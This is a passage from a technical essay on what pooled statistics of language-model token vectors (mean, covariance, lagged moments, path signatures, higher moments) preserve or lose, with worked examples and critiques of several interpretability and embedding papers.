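The second moment does not determine the set of token vectors, since changing U can turn one set into another. Goodfire's description of the lost information as token identity and absolute position is therefore too narrow if it suggests that the set is preserved.

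This also limits Goodfire's label-free training, which trains the compressed matrix to reconstruct M. Goodfire compares this to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. The comparison relies on X'X and XX' having the same Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of their squared entries. XX' contains the dot product of every pair of tokens. Replacing X with QX, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, generally changes these dot products but leaves X'X unchanged, so even a perfect reconstruction of M would determine the sequence only up to multiplication by an orthogonal matrix.

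### What if the model has already combined the features?

A contextual model might make the second moment unnecessary. A transformer's layers are nonlinear, so the model could compute "this motif lies in a loop" as a single feature. If a linear probe can read that feature from each token, the mean preserves its average.

In the two-token example, suppose the model adds a third coordinate that is 1 when a token has both features. Sequence A becomes (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and sequence B becomes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The means are now (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2, 0), so a linear probe on the mean can distinguish the sequences.

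Goodfire acknowledges that every pooling method depends on what the model has encoded, but argues that the mean still loses information about which features occur together. Even if the model has a feature for "disrupted", averaging separates that feature from its context, so the mean may not show which motif or loop was disrupted.

This is a good reply if the task requires that detail. If the task is only to predict whether a protein binds, one feature for "motif in a loop" may be enough. The model could also have a separate "disrupted" feature for each motif, and the mean would then show which one was affected. Goodfire's claim that averaging inevitably erases combinations is therefore too strong for any particular combination.

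The argument for the second moment is more convincing for combinations in general, because a model has limited room for them. Suppose a set of features is always 0 or 1 and can occur in any combination. For linear probes to read every feature and every pair exactly, the model needs one dimension for each. With 90 features, that makes 90 + 4,005 = 4,095 dimensions, which nearly fills a model of width 4,096. A model can store more pairs approximately, especially if most of them are rare, but it may not store the pair that a new task needs. The second moment makes all pairs available, whether or not the model has stored them separately.

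Sarfati and colleagues argue that pooling can recover information that no single position retains, because a token vector contains information from earlier tokens only in a compressed and filtered form. This reason to pool applies to the mean as well as to the second moment.

One could test this directly by labeling individual tokens for the combination and training a linear and a quadratic probe on them. If the linear probe detects the combination in held-out tokens, its average score can be computed from μ. If only the quadratic probe does, M contains information that a linear probe on the mean cannot use.

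Comparing pooled probes gives weaker evidence. In *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, ching-goodfire reports that covariance pooling had a 93% chance of ranking a harmful variant above a harmless one, compared with 88% for mean pooling on the same protein-model vectors. This suggests that the mean lost useful information, but that information may not have been about which features occurred together. The token vectors were differences between mutated and original proteins, and differences in opposite directions cancel when averaged but not when squared first.

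## What does covariance say about spread, and when does losing it matter?

Suppose every token in one film review scores 0 along a direction that separates praise from criticism, while in another review half the tokens score 1 and half score −1. Both reviews have a mean score of 0, but the variance is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The covariance matrix Σ gives the variance along any direction w as w'Σw.

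### Total spread and its directions

The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the coordinates. Their sum, the trace, is the average squared distance of the token vectors from their mean:

tr Σ = average over tokens of ‖x_t − μ‖².

In the token sequence (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 2), the squared distances from the mean (1, 1) are 1, 1 and 2. Their average is 4/3, which is also the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries, 2/3 and 2/3.

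The eigenvalues of Σ split this total, the trace, among perpendicular directions. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the tokens' scores along one of them. In the example, the variance is 1 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 1/3 along (1, −1).

A model of width 4,096 has 4,096 eigenvalues, so researchers often reduce them to one number. Dividing each eigenvalue by the trace gives shares p_i that sum to 1. The spectral entropy is

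H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i,

and the effective rank is exp(H), using natural logarithms. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are 0, the effective rank is k. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, it is close to 1. The shares in the example are 3/4 and 1/4, which give an entropy of 0.56 and an effective rank of 1.75.

The effective rank does not depend on the amount of spread. Doubling every token's distance from the mean multiplies the trace by four but leaves the effective rank unchanged. Two sequences can also have the same effective rank while varying in entirely different directions.

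The effective rank also depends on whether one subtracts the mean first. Since M = Σ + μμ', a long mean vector gives M one large eigenvalue. Adding 10 to both coordinates of every token in the example leaves the effective rank of Σ at 1.75 but lowers that of M from 1.38 to 1.01. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, calculate the entropy without subtracting the mean and interpret it as a measure of how widely a prompt's tokens are spread. But a low value can also mean that the tokens are far from the origin in a similar direction.

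### The same eigenvalues in a token-by-token matrix

Let Y be the token matrix after subtracting μ from every row. Then Σ = Y'Y/T is a d by d matrix. Multiplying in the other order gives YY', a T by T matrix containing the dot product of every pair of centred tokens.

The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, apart from the factor T. If Σv = λv and λ is not 0, then Y'Yv = Tλv. Multiplying both sides by Y gives

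YY'(Yv) = Tλ(Yv),

so Yv is an eigenvector of YY' with eigenvalue Tλ. The same argument works in reverse. In the three-token example, YY' has rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). Its eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0, and dividing the first two by T = 3 gives the eigenvalues of Σ.

For a prompt of 200 tokens and a model of width 4,096, one can find the covariance spectrum from a 200 by 200 matrix. The covariance of T tokens has at most T − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, because the centred tokens sum to zero. The length of a short sequence therefore limits its effective rank, which makes sequences of different lengths hard to compare.

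Σ shows which features vary together but loses which tokens they vary in, while YY' shows which tokens differ from the mean in similar ways but loses which features are responsible. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) uses YY' divided by the width d, which it calls a token covariance map, to study how language models process multiple-choice questions. The map's rows and columns correspond to positions in the prompt, so it shows how the tokens of the question relate to those of each answer.

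Eliasof calculated these maps for 14 models from four families on 12 benchmarks, giving 19,880 combinations of prompt and model. In 99.97% of them, the effective rank was lowest at a layer between the first and the last. It then rose by an average of 23.2 by the final layer. This pattern was almost absent in an untrained model and developed during training.

He interprets the pattern as "compress-then-compare", meaning the model first compresses the prompt and later compares the answers. The evidence for compression is not specific to choosing an answer, since the low-rank layers were almost the same when he asked models only to inspect the options. The evidence for comparison comes from the blocks of the map that relate parts of the prompt to each other. Replacing the answers with placeholders of similar length preserved the compression but reduced the later increase in these blocks.

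The map can also show where a change occurred, which the eigenvalues cannot. Eliasof edited one answer in each of 960 prompts and guessed that the edited answer was the one whose block changed most. The guess was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% by chance. However, the geometric summaries did not consistently predict whether a model would answer a question correctly.

### One long token can dominate the spectrum

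A low effective rank may reflect a single token rather than the whole prompt. Many language models place a special marker at the start of a text, and its vector can become extremely long in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that a token with such a long vector forces the spectral entropy down.

The main step is short. The largest eigenvalue of X'X is the largest possible value of ‖Xu‖² for a vector u of length 1. If u points in the direction of the first token, ‖Xu‖² is at least ‖x_1‖². The largest eigenvalue's share of the total is therefore at least

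‖x_1‖² / (‖x_1‖² + … + ‖x_T‖²).

If the first of 100 token vectors is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, this share is above 99.98%, however varied the other 99 are.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested this in Llama 3 8B by removing the first feed-forward network's contribution to the starting marker, which stopped the marker's vector from growing. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. This is good evidence that the marker's long vector causes most of the drop in that model.

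They did not subtract the mean, but doing so would hardly change the result. If one token is so long that the others are negligible, subtracting the mean reduces the total squared length by a fraction 1/T, where T is the number of tokens. For 100 tokens, that is 1%. The minimum that Eliasof found could therefore have the same cause, at least in part.

In one of his checks, he scales every centred token to length 1. The minimum between the first and last layers remains in 91.3% of cases, but this does not rule out the effect of a long token. If the first of 100 tokens is 1,000 times as long as the others, it shifts the mean by about ten times the length of an ordinary token. After that mean is subtracted, the other 99 tokens all point in nearly the same direction, and scaling them to length 1 does not change their directions. Removing the long token before calculating the mean would be a better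 check.

Even without this problem, effective rank is a poor guide to how useful a layer is. Skean and colleagues found that a layer near the middle often produced better text embeddings than the last one, even though entropy in decoder models dips around there. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) picks high-entropy layers for speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by drafting tokens with less compute and then checking them. But Llama 3.1 8B also has high entropy in its first layer, so the method also requires the chosen layer to be in the second half of the model.

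### What mean and variance say about a rare token

Suppose 999 tokens score 0 on a feature and one token scores 10. The mean is m = 0.01. The average square is 100/1,000 = 0.1, so the variance is 0.1 − 0.01² = 0.0999. These two numbers limit how high any token can score. If s is the standard deviation,

max ≤ m + s√(T − 1).

Here s is about 0.316 and √999 is about 31.6, which gives a limit of exactly 10.

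To see why, let the highest score be m + a. The deviations of the other T − 1 tokens must add up to −a, and the sum of their squares is smallest, at a²/(T − 1), when they are all equal. The sum of all squared deviations, Ts², is therefore at least a² + a²/(T − 1) = a²T/(T − 1), so a is at most s√(T − 1). It equals this limit when all the other tokens have the same score, as they do here.

But the limit does not show that such a token exists. If 500 tokens score about 0.326 and the other 500 score about −0.306, the mean and variance are the same, and no token stands out.

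The mean and variance limit the highest score more tightly if scores cannot be negative. The average square is then at most the highest score times the mean, so the highest score is at least 0.1/0.01 = 10. Combined with the upper limit, this means one token must score exactly 10 and the rest 0. Even a little background activity makes the highest score less certain. If about half of the other 999 tokens score 0.2 instead of 0, the mean and variance only narrow it to between about 1.1 and 10.5.

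Variance also dilutes high scores less than the mean does. A token with score a adds a/T to the mean but a²/T to the average square. Suppose the other scores are independent, normally distributed noise around 0 with standard deviation σ. The token then shifts the average square by about

(a/σ)² / √(2T)

standard deviations. In the earlier example with a score of 1, noise of 0.2 and 1,000 tokens, that is 0.56, compared with 0.16 for the mean. To remain detectable as T grows, the score only has to grow in proportion to the fourth root of T, rather than its square root.

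This advantage depends on the noise having the same variance in every text. Otherwise a high variance could come from either a rare token or a noisier text. Higher moments, such as kurtosis, can help distinguish the two.

The same limit applies to whole vectors, so no token can be farther from the mean than √((T − 1) tr Σ). In a long text, one token can be far from the rest even when the trace is small.

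### How much spread do text encoders lose?

Hara and colleagues measured how often averaging hides a difference in spread between real texts. They first divide each text's token vectors by the length of their mean, so that the new mean has length 1. They then compare two texts with these distances:

d_μ = ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² / 4,

d_Σ = tr(Σ_1 + Σ_2 − 2(Σ_1^½ Σ_2 Σ_1^½)^½) / 4.

The subscripts refer to the two texts, and the exponent ½ means a matrix square root. When the two covariances have the same eigenvectors, the second formula simplifies to the sum of the squared differences between the texts' standard deviations along each eigenvector, divided by 4. For example, if both texts vary only along the same direction, with variances 1 and 4, then d_Σ = (1 − 2)²/4 = 1/4. If each text varies along only one direction with variance 1, and the two directions are perpendicular, then d_Σ = (1 + 1)/4 =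 1/2.

Both formulas come from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the mass of one distribution has to move to turn it into another, using the plan with the smallest average squared distance. Calculating it for general distributions in many dimensions takes a lot of computation, but there is a formula for normal distributions. Hara and colleagues therefore replace each text's token vectors with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. A quarter of the squared Wasserstein distance between these normal distributions is exactly d_μ + d_Σ. The distance between the original token distributions is always at least as large as the distance between the normal ones.

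They combine the two parts into a score called SOCM, for second-order collapse by mean pooling:

SOCM = (1 − d_μ) d_Σ.

The score is high when two texts have similar means but different covariances. It is 0 when the covariances are equal or the means point in opposite directions. It lies between 0 and 1 as long as the trace of each scaled covariance is at most 2. For token vectors of equal length, this is true if the average cosine between different tokens is at least 1/3.

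The Wasserstein distance justifies the two factors but not multiplying them. Hara and colleagues chose the product because it has five properties they wanted, such as falling as the means move apart. They note that raising each factor to any positive power would preserve these properties. A score of 0.4 therefore has no clear meaning by itself, though it is still useful to compare models' scores under the same formula.

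The experiment compared all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 Wikipedia texts. It used four pretrained models and eight text encoders made from them by contrastive fine-tuning, which trains a model to give related texts similar embeddings and unrelated texts different ones. A repeat of the experiment used passages from MS MARCO, a web search dataset.

| Model | Fine-tuned from | SOCM, Wikipedia | SOCM, MS MARCO |
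|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | – | 0.396 | 0.491 |
| Unsupervised SimCSE | BERT | 0.193 | 0.269 |
| E5-base | BERT | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| GTE-base | BERT | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| MiniLM | – | 0.242 | 0.289 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | MiniLM | 0.313 | 0.348 |
| E5-small | MiniLM | 0.099 | 0.085 |
| GTE-small | MiniLM | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| MPNet | – | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | MPNet | 0.100 | 0.094 |
| nomic-bert-2048 | – | 0.139 | 0.110 |
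| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | nomic-bert-2048 | 0.122 | 0.133 |

Fine-tuning usually lowered the score, most sharply for the E5 and GTE encoders. For example, two unrelated Wikipedia texts, one about a Virginia Woolf novel and the other about a man born in Prince Edward Island, scored 0.618 with BERT but 0.024 with GTE-base.

The clearest exception is all-MiniLM-L12-v2, whose score rose on both datasets. The nomic encoder's score also rose on MS MARCO. In a third test, pairing search queries with passages chosen as difficult wrong answers, all eight encoders scored lower than their original models, but all-MiniLM-L12-v2 fell only from 0.340 to 0.330. Contrastive fine-tuning therefore doesn't reliably produce a low score. A model can also score low without it, since MPNet scored lower before contrastive fine-tuning than SimCSE did after it.

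### Why the scores fall

Hara and colleagues attribute the low scores to concentration, meaning that the token vectors of a text lie close to their mean. They measure concentration by the relative spread tr Σ/‖μ‖² and prove two theorems about it.

The first describes how a transformer layer can concentrate its tokens. It assumes that the input vectors are independent draws from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, and that the attention weights are fixed. It then follows the spread through three steps:

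1. Attention mixes the tokens. The expected spread of its output is at most λ times that of the input. If every token gives the same weights to the other tokens, they all receive the same output and λ is 0.
2. The layer adds this output to the original token vectors. The new spread is at most (1 + √λ)² times the input spread. Dividing the input spread by the squared length of the new mean gives a ratio r.
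3. A further transformation changes each token separately, and multiplies the relative spread by at most C.

The relative spread at the end, calculated from expected values, is therefore at most

C(1 + √λ)² r.

If λ is less than 1, this is below 4rC, so the tokens become concentrated when r and C are small.

λ was below 1 in every layer of both BERT and GTE-base, so it does not explain the difference between them. The models differed more clearly in r, which fell close to 0 in the last layer of GTE-base, meaning that the original differences between tokens had become small compared with the new mean. The theorem shows where concentration can occur, but not why fine-tuning makes r small, a question Hara and colleagues leave open.

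The second theorem connects concentration to the score. If both texts have a relative spread below ε, their SOCM is below ε/2. The proof uses

SOCM ≤ d_Σ ≤ (tr Σ_1 + tr Σ_2)/4 < ε/2,

where the covariances are those of the scaled vectors. The first step drops the factor 1 − d_μ, and the second drops the term that compares the two covariances. The score must therefore be low for any two concentrated texts, no matter how different their covariances are in shape or how similar their means are.

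Models with lower SOCM scores also tended to do better on MTEB, a benchmark of 41 text-embedding tasks. The rank correlation across the 12 models was −0.678, compared with −0.622 for relative spread alone. With so few models, that difference is too small to favour SOCM. The correlation is also weak evidence that avoiding collapse improves performance. Eight of the models are fine-tuned versions of the other four, and contrastive fine-tuning could improve the benchmark results and reduce the spread without one causing the other.

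### Does a low score mean the mean kept the information?

A low score can mean that the spread is small relative to the mean. The earlier sequences A, with tokens (1, 1) and (0, 0), and B, with tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), have the same mean but different covariances, and their SOCM is 0.5. Adding 10 to both coordinates of every token leaves the means identical and the covariances unchanged, but SOCM falls to about 0.001 because the means are much longer. The mean still cannot distinguish A from B, and a linear probe on Σ can do so as easily as before.

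Whether this loss matters depends on the application. A search engine that compares texts by the cosine between their embeddings might rank them almost the same way even if it could include a difference that is tiny relative to the mean. A trained probe, however, can give a small but consistent difference a large weight. For a probe, the loss matters mainly if texts with different labels have nearly the same mean, and we can learn little about that from an average over random pairs of Wikipedia texts.

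Concentrated tokens can also include a few that are very different from the rest. If a text has 100 token vectors of equal length and a relative spread of 0.1, two of them could still point exactly opposite to the mean.

Hara and colleagues also report d_μ and d_Σ separately. The fine-tuned encoders tend to have small values of d_Σ, which supports the explanation that there is little spread to lose. The encoders may also have moved useful information into the mean, since contrastive training rewards them only for what the average contains. SOCM cannot show whether this happened. One could test it by finding a property that a probe can read from BERT's covariance but not from its mean, then checking whether a probe can read that property from GTE-base's mean.

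The language models that researchers usually probe have had no such training. They are trained to predict the next token at each position, an objective that doesn't directly reward putting useful information into an average over positions. None of the 12 models in the experiment was this kind of language model.

SOCM could also give meaningless results for these models if the text starts with a token whose vector is extremely long. Suppose this vector is the same in every text and the other vectors are negligible. The relative spread of a text of T tokens is then T − 1, far above the limit of 2 that keeps the score between 0 and 1. For texts of 101 and 401 tokens, the standard deviations after scaling are 10 and 20, so SOCM is (20 − 10)²/4 = 25. For two texts of the same length, it is 0. The score depends only on the number of tokens in each text, so one would have to remove the first token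 before measuring how much the mean loses.

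## What happens to word order when tokens are pooled?

Pooling token vectors into moments discards the order of the vectors, but the moments can still contain information about word order. A contextual model computes the vectors from the ordered words before pooling, so each vector can contain information about its word's position and neighbours.

### Dog bites man

If each word has one fixed vector, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" consist of the same three vectors, so no probe on any moment can tell them apart. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) compares texts with shuffled versions of themselves, and it uses fixed word vectors so that shuffling changes only the order of the vectors.

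In a contextual model, the vector for "dog" can depend on its role in the sentence. Suppose the model adds a vector s to the subject and a vector o to the object. Writing each word for its vector, the two means are

(dog + s + bites + man + o) / 3 and (man + s + bites + dog + o) / 3,

which are equal. The token vectors show who bit whom, but the mean does not.

The second moment M preserves the difference between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Let u be a direction that scores 1 on "dog", and v a direction that scores 1 on s, with both scoring 0 on everything else. Then u'Mv is 1/3 for "dog bites man" and 0 for "man bites dog".

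The mean can distinguish the sentences if context affects different words differently. For example, the model might have a feature that is active only when "dog" is the subject. Its average is 1/3 in the first sentence and 0 in the second.

### Tokens with a position code

The second moment can even contain the entire sequence. Suppose each token vector has two parts, [x_t; p_t], where x_t describes the word and p_t is a code of m numbers for position t. The mean of these longer vectors is the same for every ordering of the words, because it averages the words and the codes separately. If P is the T by m matrix of codes, the second moment is

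[ X'X/T  X'P/T ]
[ P'X/T  P'P/T ].

The cross block C = X'P/T averages the products of word features and position codes. In the simplest case, p_t is a one-hot vector with a 1 in position t. Column t of C is then x_t/T, so we can read off the tokens one by one.

The same is possible whenever the codes are linearly independent, meaning that no code is a weighted sum of the others. PP' is then invertible, and

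X' = T C P'(PP')⁻¹.

Substituting X'P/T for C confirms this, since the expression becomes X'PP'(PP')⁻¹ = X'. The length T equals the rank of P'P/T. The orthogonal matrix Q in the earlier theorem must now also satisfy QP = P, and only the identity does.

The codes can be linearly independent only if each has at least as many coordinates as there are tokens. The cross block then contains at least as many numbers as X, so it does not compress the sequence.

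Shorter codes preserve part of the order. Suppose p_t is the number t and the word vectors are one-hot. The cross block then contains the sum of each word's positions, divided by T. For "dog bites man", the entry is 1/3 for "dog" and 1 for "man", and these swap for "man bites dog". But "a b b a" and "b a a b" give the same result, because each letter's positions add up to 5. Adding t² to the code would distinguish them, since the squared positions of "a" add up to 17 in the first and 13 in the second.

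Real models meet these conditions only partly. The original transformer adds a position code to each word's embedding, so the code is not in separate coordinates. If the words and codes span overlapping directions, one cannot cleanly separate X'P from the rest of the second moment. Many newer models add no code to the embeddings. Rotary encodings and ALiBi, two common alternatives, change how strongly tokens attend to each other depending on their distance, so position affects the token vectors only through attention.

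For exact recovery, the pooled layer would need a code that

- a linear map can separate from the rest of the vector
- is the same for a given position in every text
- is linearly independent across all T positions.

A model of width 4,096 cannot meet the last condition for texts longer than 4,096 tokens. Even for shorter texts, the codes of neighbouring positions may be so similar that small errors in C become large errors in the recovered tokens.

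A probe rarely needs the exact sequence, though. If even one coordinate increases through the text, M can show whether a feature tends to occur early or late. So Goodfire's statement that the second moment discards absolute position is true of the row numbers in X, but not of positions the model has stored in the vectors.

### How a word pair becomes a feature of one token

Attention can also copy information about the previous word into each token. Suppose a token vector has one set of one-hot coordinates for the current word and another for the previous word. Take these two sentences:

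- the dog bites the man today
- the man bites the dog today

In both sentences, the previous words are "the" twice and "dog", "bites" and "man" once each, so the means are equal. Averaging the previous-word coordinates gives the frequencies of all the words except the last, so the average reveals nothing about word order except how the sentence ends.

The second moment pairs each word with the one before it. Its entry for "bites" preceded by "dog" is 1/6 in the first sentence and 0 in the second. If a feed-forward network turns this pair into a single feature of the token "bites", the mean also preserves the pair.

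A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, too many for a model to have a separate direction for each. Even a full count of neighbouring pairs would not always determine the word order. For example, "a b a c a" and "a c a b a" both contain the pairs ab, ba, ac and ca exactly once.

### Pooled statistics that keep order

Instead of relying on the model to store order in its vectors, one can choose a summary that depends on order. The lagged moment multiplies each token by the next one:

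L = (x_1 x_2' + x_2 x_3' + … + x_{T−1} x_T') / (T − 1).

Entry (i, j) of L measures how strongly feature i in one token goes with feature j in the next. With one-hot vectors, this entry is the share of neighbouring pairs in which word j follows word i. For "dog bites man", the entries for "dog bites" and "bites man" are both 1/2. Reversing a sequence transposes L, so "man bites dog" has the same entries with rows and columns swapped. Averaging L with its transpose would erase the difference between the two sentences.

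A linear probe on L computes the average of x_t' W x_{t+1}. L is a block of the second moment of the vectors [x_t; x_{t+1}], so the algebra of second moments applies to it.

The paired tokens can also be more than one step apart. At a distance of two, "a b a c a" contains b followed by c, while "a c a b a" contains c followed by b. But each distance needs its own d by d matrix, so this takes many matrices if the relevant features can be anywhere from 20 to 200 tokens apart. Eliasof measures local structure with a single number, the share of his token-by-token map's total absolute value that comes from tokens at most four positions apart.

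A position-weighted mean is much smaller. It multiplies each token by a weight g(t/T) before averaging:

average over tokens of g(t/T) x_t.

For example, a researcher can average the first and second halves of a text separately. Each choice of weights produces d numbers, like one column of X'P/T, but the researcher, not the model, supplies the position code. Position-weighted means have the disadvantage of changing when the same passage moves to another part of the text, whereas a lagged moment barely changes.

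Path signatures provide a more complete set of order-sensitive statistics. Chevyrev and Oberhauser (2018), in *Signature moments to characterize laws of stochastic processes*, use them to extend moments from vectors to paths. To turn tokens into a path, start at the origin and move in a straight line by x_1, then by x_2, and so on. The first level of the signature is the total movement, Tμ. The second level is

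S = Σ_{s<t} x_s x_t' + ½ Σ_t x_t x_t'.

The first sum runs over all pairs of tokens in which s comes before t, however far apart they are. The second comes from pairs of points on the same straight segment, half of which are in the required order. With one-hot vectors, the entry for "dog" and "man" is 1 when "dog" comes first and 0 when "man" does.

Adding S to its transpose gives T²μμ', which depends only on the sum of the tokens. S therefore adds only the difference between its entries (i, j) and (j, i), which shows which of the two features tends to come first. S does not determine the second moment. For example, the tokens (1, 1) and (0, 0) trace the same straight line as two tokens equal to (1/2, 1/2), so their signatures are identical, although their second moments differ.

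Higher levels use ordered products of three or more tokens. As Chevyrev and Oberhauser explain, the full signature determines a path except for its speed and any stretches that it immediately retraces. A token x followed by −x, for example, leaves no trace. One can fix both problems by adding time as a coordinate, which here means appending a constant 1 to every token. The path then always moves forward in that coordinate and cannot retrace itself. The second level now also includes

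Σ_t (T − t + ½) x_t,

a position-weighted sum that gives earlier tokens more weight.

For random paths, Chevyrev and Oberhauser multiply each level by a scaling factor that keeps the high levels from growing too fast, then average over many paths. Their main theorem shows that this average determines the distribution of the paths, apart from the same ambiguities. An earlier theorem required the distribution to have compact support, which excludes common processes such as Brownian motion.

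The size of a signature limits its use. For tokens of width d, level k has d^k entries, so the third level has about 69 billion at a width of 4,096. If the tokens are first compressed to 10 dimensions, the first three levels together have only 1,110 entries. Recursive algorithms can also compare two signatures without writing them out.

### Testing pooled vectors for order

Adi and colleagues gave a classifier the mean of a sentence's fixed word vectors, along with the vectors of two words from the sentence, and had it predict which word came first. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the mean is the same whatever order the words are in.

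The explanation was that some words usually come before others. Removing the sentence vector and leaving only the two words lowered accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. The mean may have added those points by indicating which other words were present. Shuffling the words of every sentence lowered accuracy to chance. A recurrent network that read the words in sequence reached 91% and did about as well on shuffled sentences, so its vectors did contain the order.

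A good test of a pooled vector must therefore control for the information in the words alone. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) shuffled texts in blocks of eight, four, two or one words before giving them to a model, then compared the mean vector with that of the original text.

| Token vectors | Cosine after shuffling blocks of eight | Cosine after shuffling single words |
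|---|---|---|
| T5, contextual | 0.906 | 0.729 |
| BERT, contextual | 0.890 | 0.724 |
| T5, fixed | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |

Shuffling cannot change the mean of fixed vectors, so the cosine in the last row should be exactly 1. Du and Ma do not explain why it is lower. Shuffling may have changed how the text was split into tokens or where it was cut off. The same problem could affect the contextual vectors, so their scores for blocks of eight are not good evidence that order matters. The further drop in the contextual vectors' score to about 0.73 is better evidence, because the score for the fixed vectors barely changed.

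The means of GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed less. This doesn't show that they contain less information about order, since a probe can use differences that hardly affect the cosine similarity.

A similar problem affects Du and Ma's test of compression. When they kept only the 32 directions with the most variance in T5's vectors, out of 512, the cosine after full shuffling rose from 0.777 to 0.966. They conclude that the discarded directions carried information about order. That may be right, but compression can also raise the cosine between unrelated texts, so one would need to measure that cosine before and after compression.

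Training affects how much information about word order there is to preserve. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) examines a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on shuffled sentences. Probes on its individual tokens were considerably worse at detecting grammatical relations. Fixed phrases such as "up to", otherwise among the easiest relations to detect, were among the hardest.

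### Shuffled DNA

In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) tested whether the order information in the mean is useful for prediction. They shuffled DNA while preserving the exact count of every 6-mer, a stretch of six neighbouring nucleotides. This extends the "a b a c a" example from pairs to groups of six. They trained linear probes on the mean vectors for 57 classification tasks. The table shows the average drop in the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

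| Model | Drop with the original probe | Drop after retraining on shuffled DNA |
|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | 0.143 | 0.079 |
| HyenaDNA | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.024 | 0.013 |

The retrained probes give the fairer comparison, because the original ones were not trained on shuffled DNA. Even with these, NTv3 did worse on shuffled DNA in 53 of the 57 tasks. HyenaDNA provides the clearest evidence that the mean of contextual vectors retains information about order. Each of its tokens is one nucleotide, so shuffling preserves the token counts and would not change a mean of fixed vectors. NTv3 and DNABERT-2 use longer tokens, so shuffling may change the token boundaries.

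Some of the drop could occur because shuffled DNA is unlike the DNA that the models trained on, which might make their vectors less informative in general. Civale and colleagues also caution that their test cannot separate absolute position from the relative arrangement of motifs.

Sensitivity to order did not guarantee better predictions. In a separate test with a different classifier, adding NTv3's mean vector to the 6-mer counts raised the average score by 0.072, but adding HyenaDNA's lowered it by 0.016. Some tasks may not need order. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy at predicting diseases stayed at 0.847 when the researchers shuffled its DNA input.

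### Who did what to whom?

Swapping two nouns is a harder test than shuffling a whole text, because the sentence remains grammatical. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares each of 94 sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", with a version that reverses the roles, "the author saved the lawyer", and a passive version that keeps them, "the author was saved by the lawyer".

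People judged the passive version to be more similar to the original, but BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon all represented the reversed version as more similar. The main results came from the vector of a single token, but averaging over tokens gave qualitatively similar results.

A mean of fixed word vectors would give the same ranking, because the reversed sentence has the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". The models' vectors may still contain information about roles, but changing the words and grammar affects cosine more than swapping the roles does.

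Denning and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell whether nouns had the same roles in two sentences, and found little evidence of this information in the sentence vectors. But the classifier mainly used the difference between the two vectors. If swapping the roles moves a vector in one direction, swapping them back moves it in the opposite direction, and a linear classifier is poorly suited to labeling both changes as "different". Denning and colleagues did find role information in some of BERT's attention weights with the same kind of classifier. A more direct test of the sentence vectors would be to train a probe to predict whether a particular noun is the one acting.

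### Recovering the text from one vector

Attempts to reconstruct text from its embedding provide stronger evidence that word order can survive. Early methods recovered only a set of words, which can't distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice", an example given in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023). *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced Vec2Text, which tries to recover the words in order. In its strongest setting, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026).

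Vec2Text guesses a text, embeds the guess, and uses the difference from the target embedding to revise the guess. If the encoder averaged fixed word vectors, "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" would have the same embedding, so Vec2Text could not use it to choose between them. GTR-base, one of the encoders Vec2Text inverts, averages contextual token vectors, so the two orders can give different embeddings.

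Some of the success may still come from the regularities that Adi and colleagues found. If a decoder can identify the words in a sentence, it can often predict their order, especially if only one order makes sense. Recovering randomly shuffled texts would be a stricter test.

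## What do third and higher moments add?

The third moment shows which sets of three features occur together in a token. Its entry (i, j, k) is the average over tokens of the product of coordinates i, j and k. If each coordinate is a feature that is either 0 or 1, this is the fraction of tokens that have all three features. In a film review, the features might mark words of praise, negated words and words about the acting. The word "convincing" in "the lead is not convincing" would have all three, which together indicate criticism of the acting.

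### Two sequences with the same mean and second moment

Each of these sequences has four tokens and three features.

| Sequence C | Sequence D |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |

In both sequences, every feature occurs in half of the tokens and every pair of features in a quarter of them, so μ and M are identical. But one token in C has all three features, and no token in D does. These are the two extremes, since with these frequencies for single features and pairs, the fraction of tokens with all three can be anything from 0 to 1/4.

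Writing −1 instead of 0 makes the pattern easier to see. C then contains the four points of {−1, 1}³ whose coordinates multiply to 1, and D contains the four whose coordinates multiply to −1. Both have a mean of zero and the identity matrix as their second moment. The average of x_1 x_2 x_3 is 1 in C and −1 in D.

The same construction works for k features. The points of {−1, 1}^k whose coordinates multiply to +1 have the same moments below order k as the points whose coordinates multiply to −1, but the two sets differ at order k. So for any fixed order, some pairs of sequences can't be distinguished by their moments up to that order.

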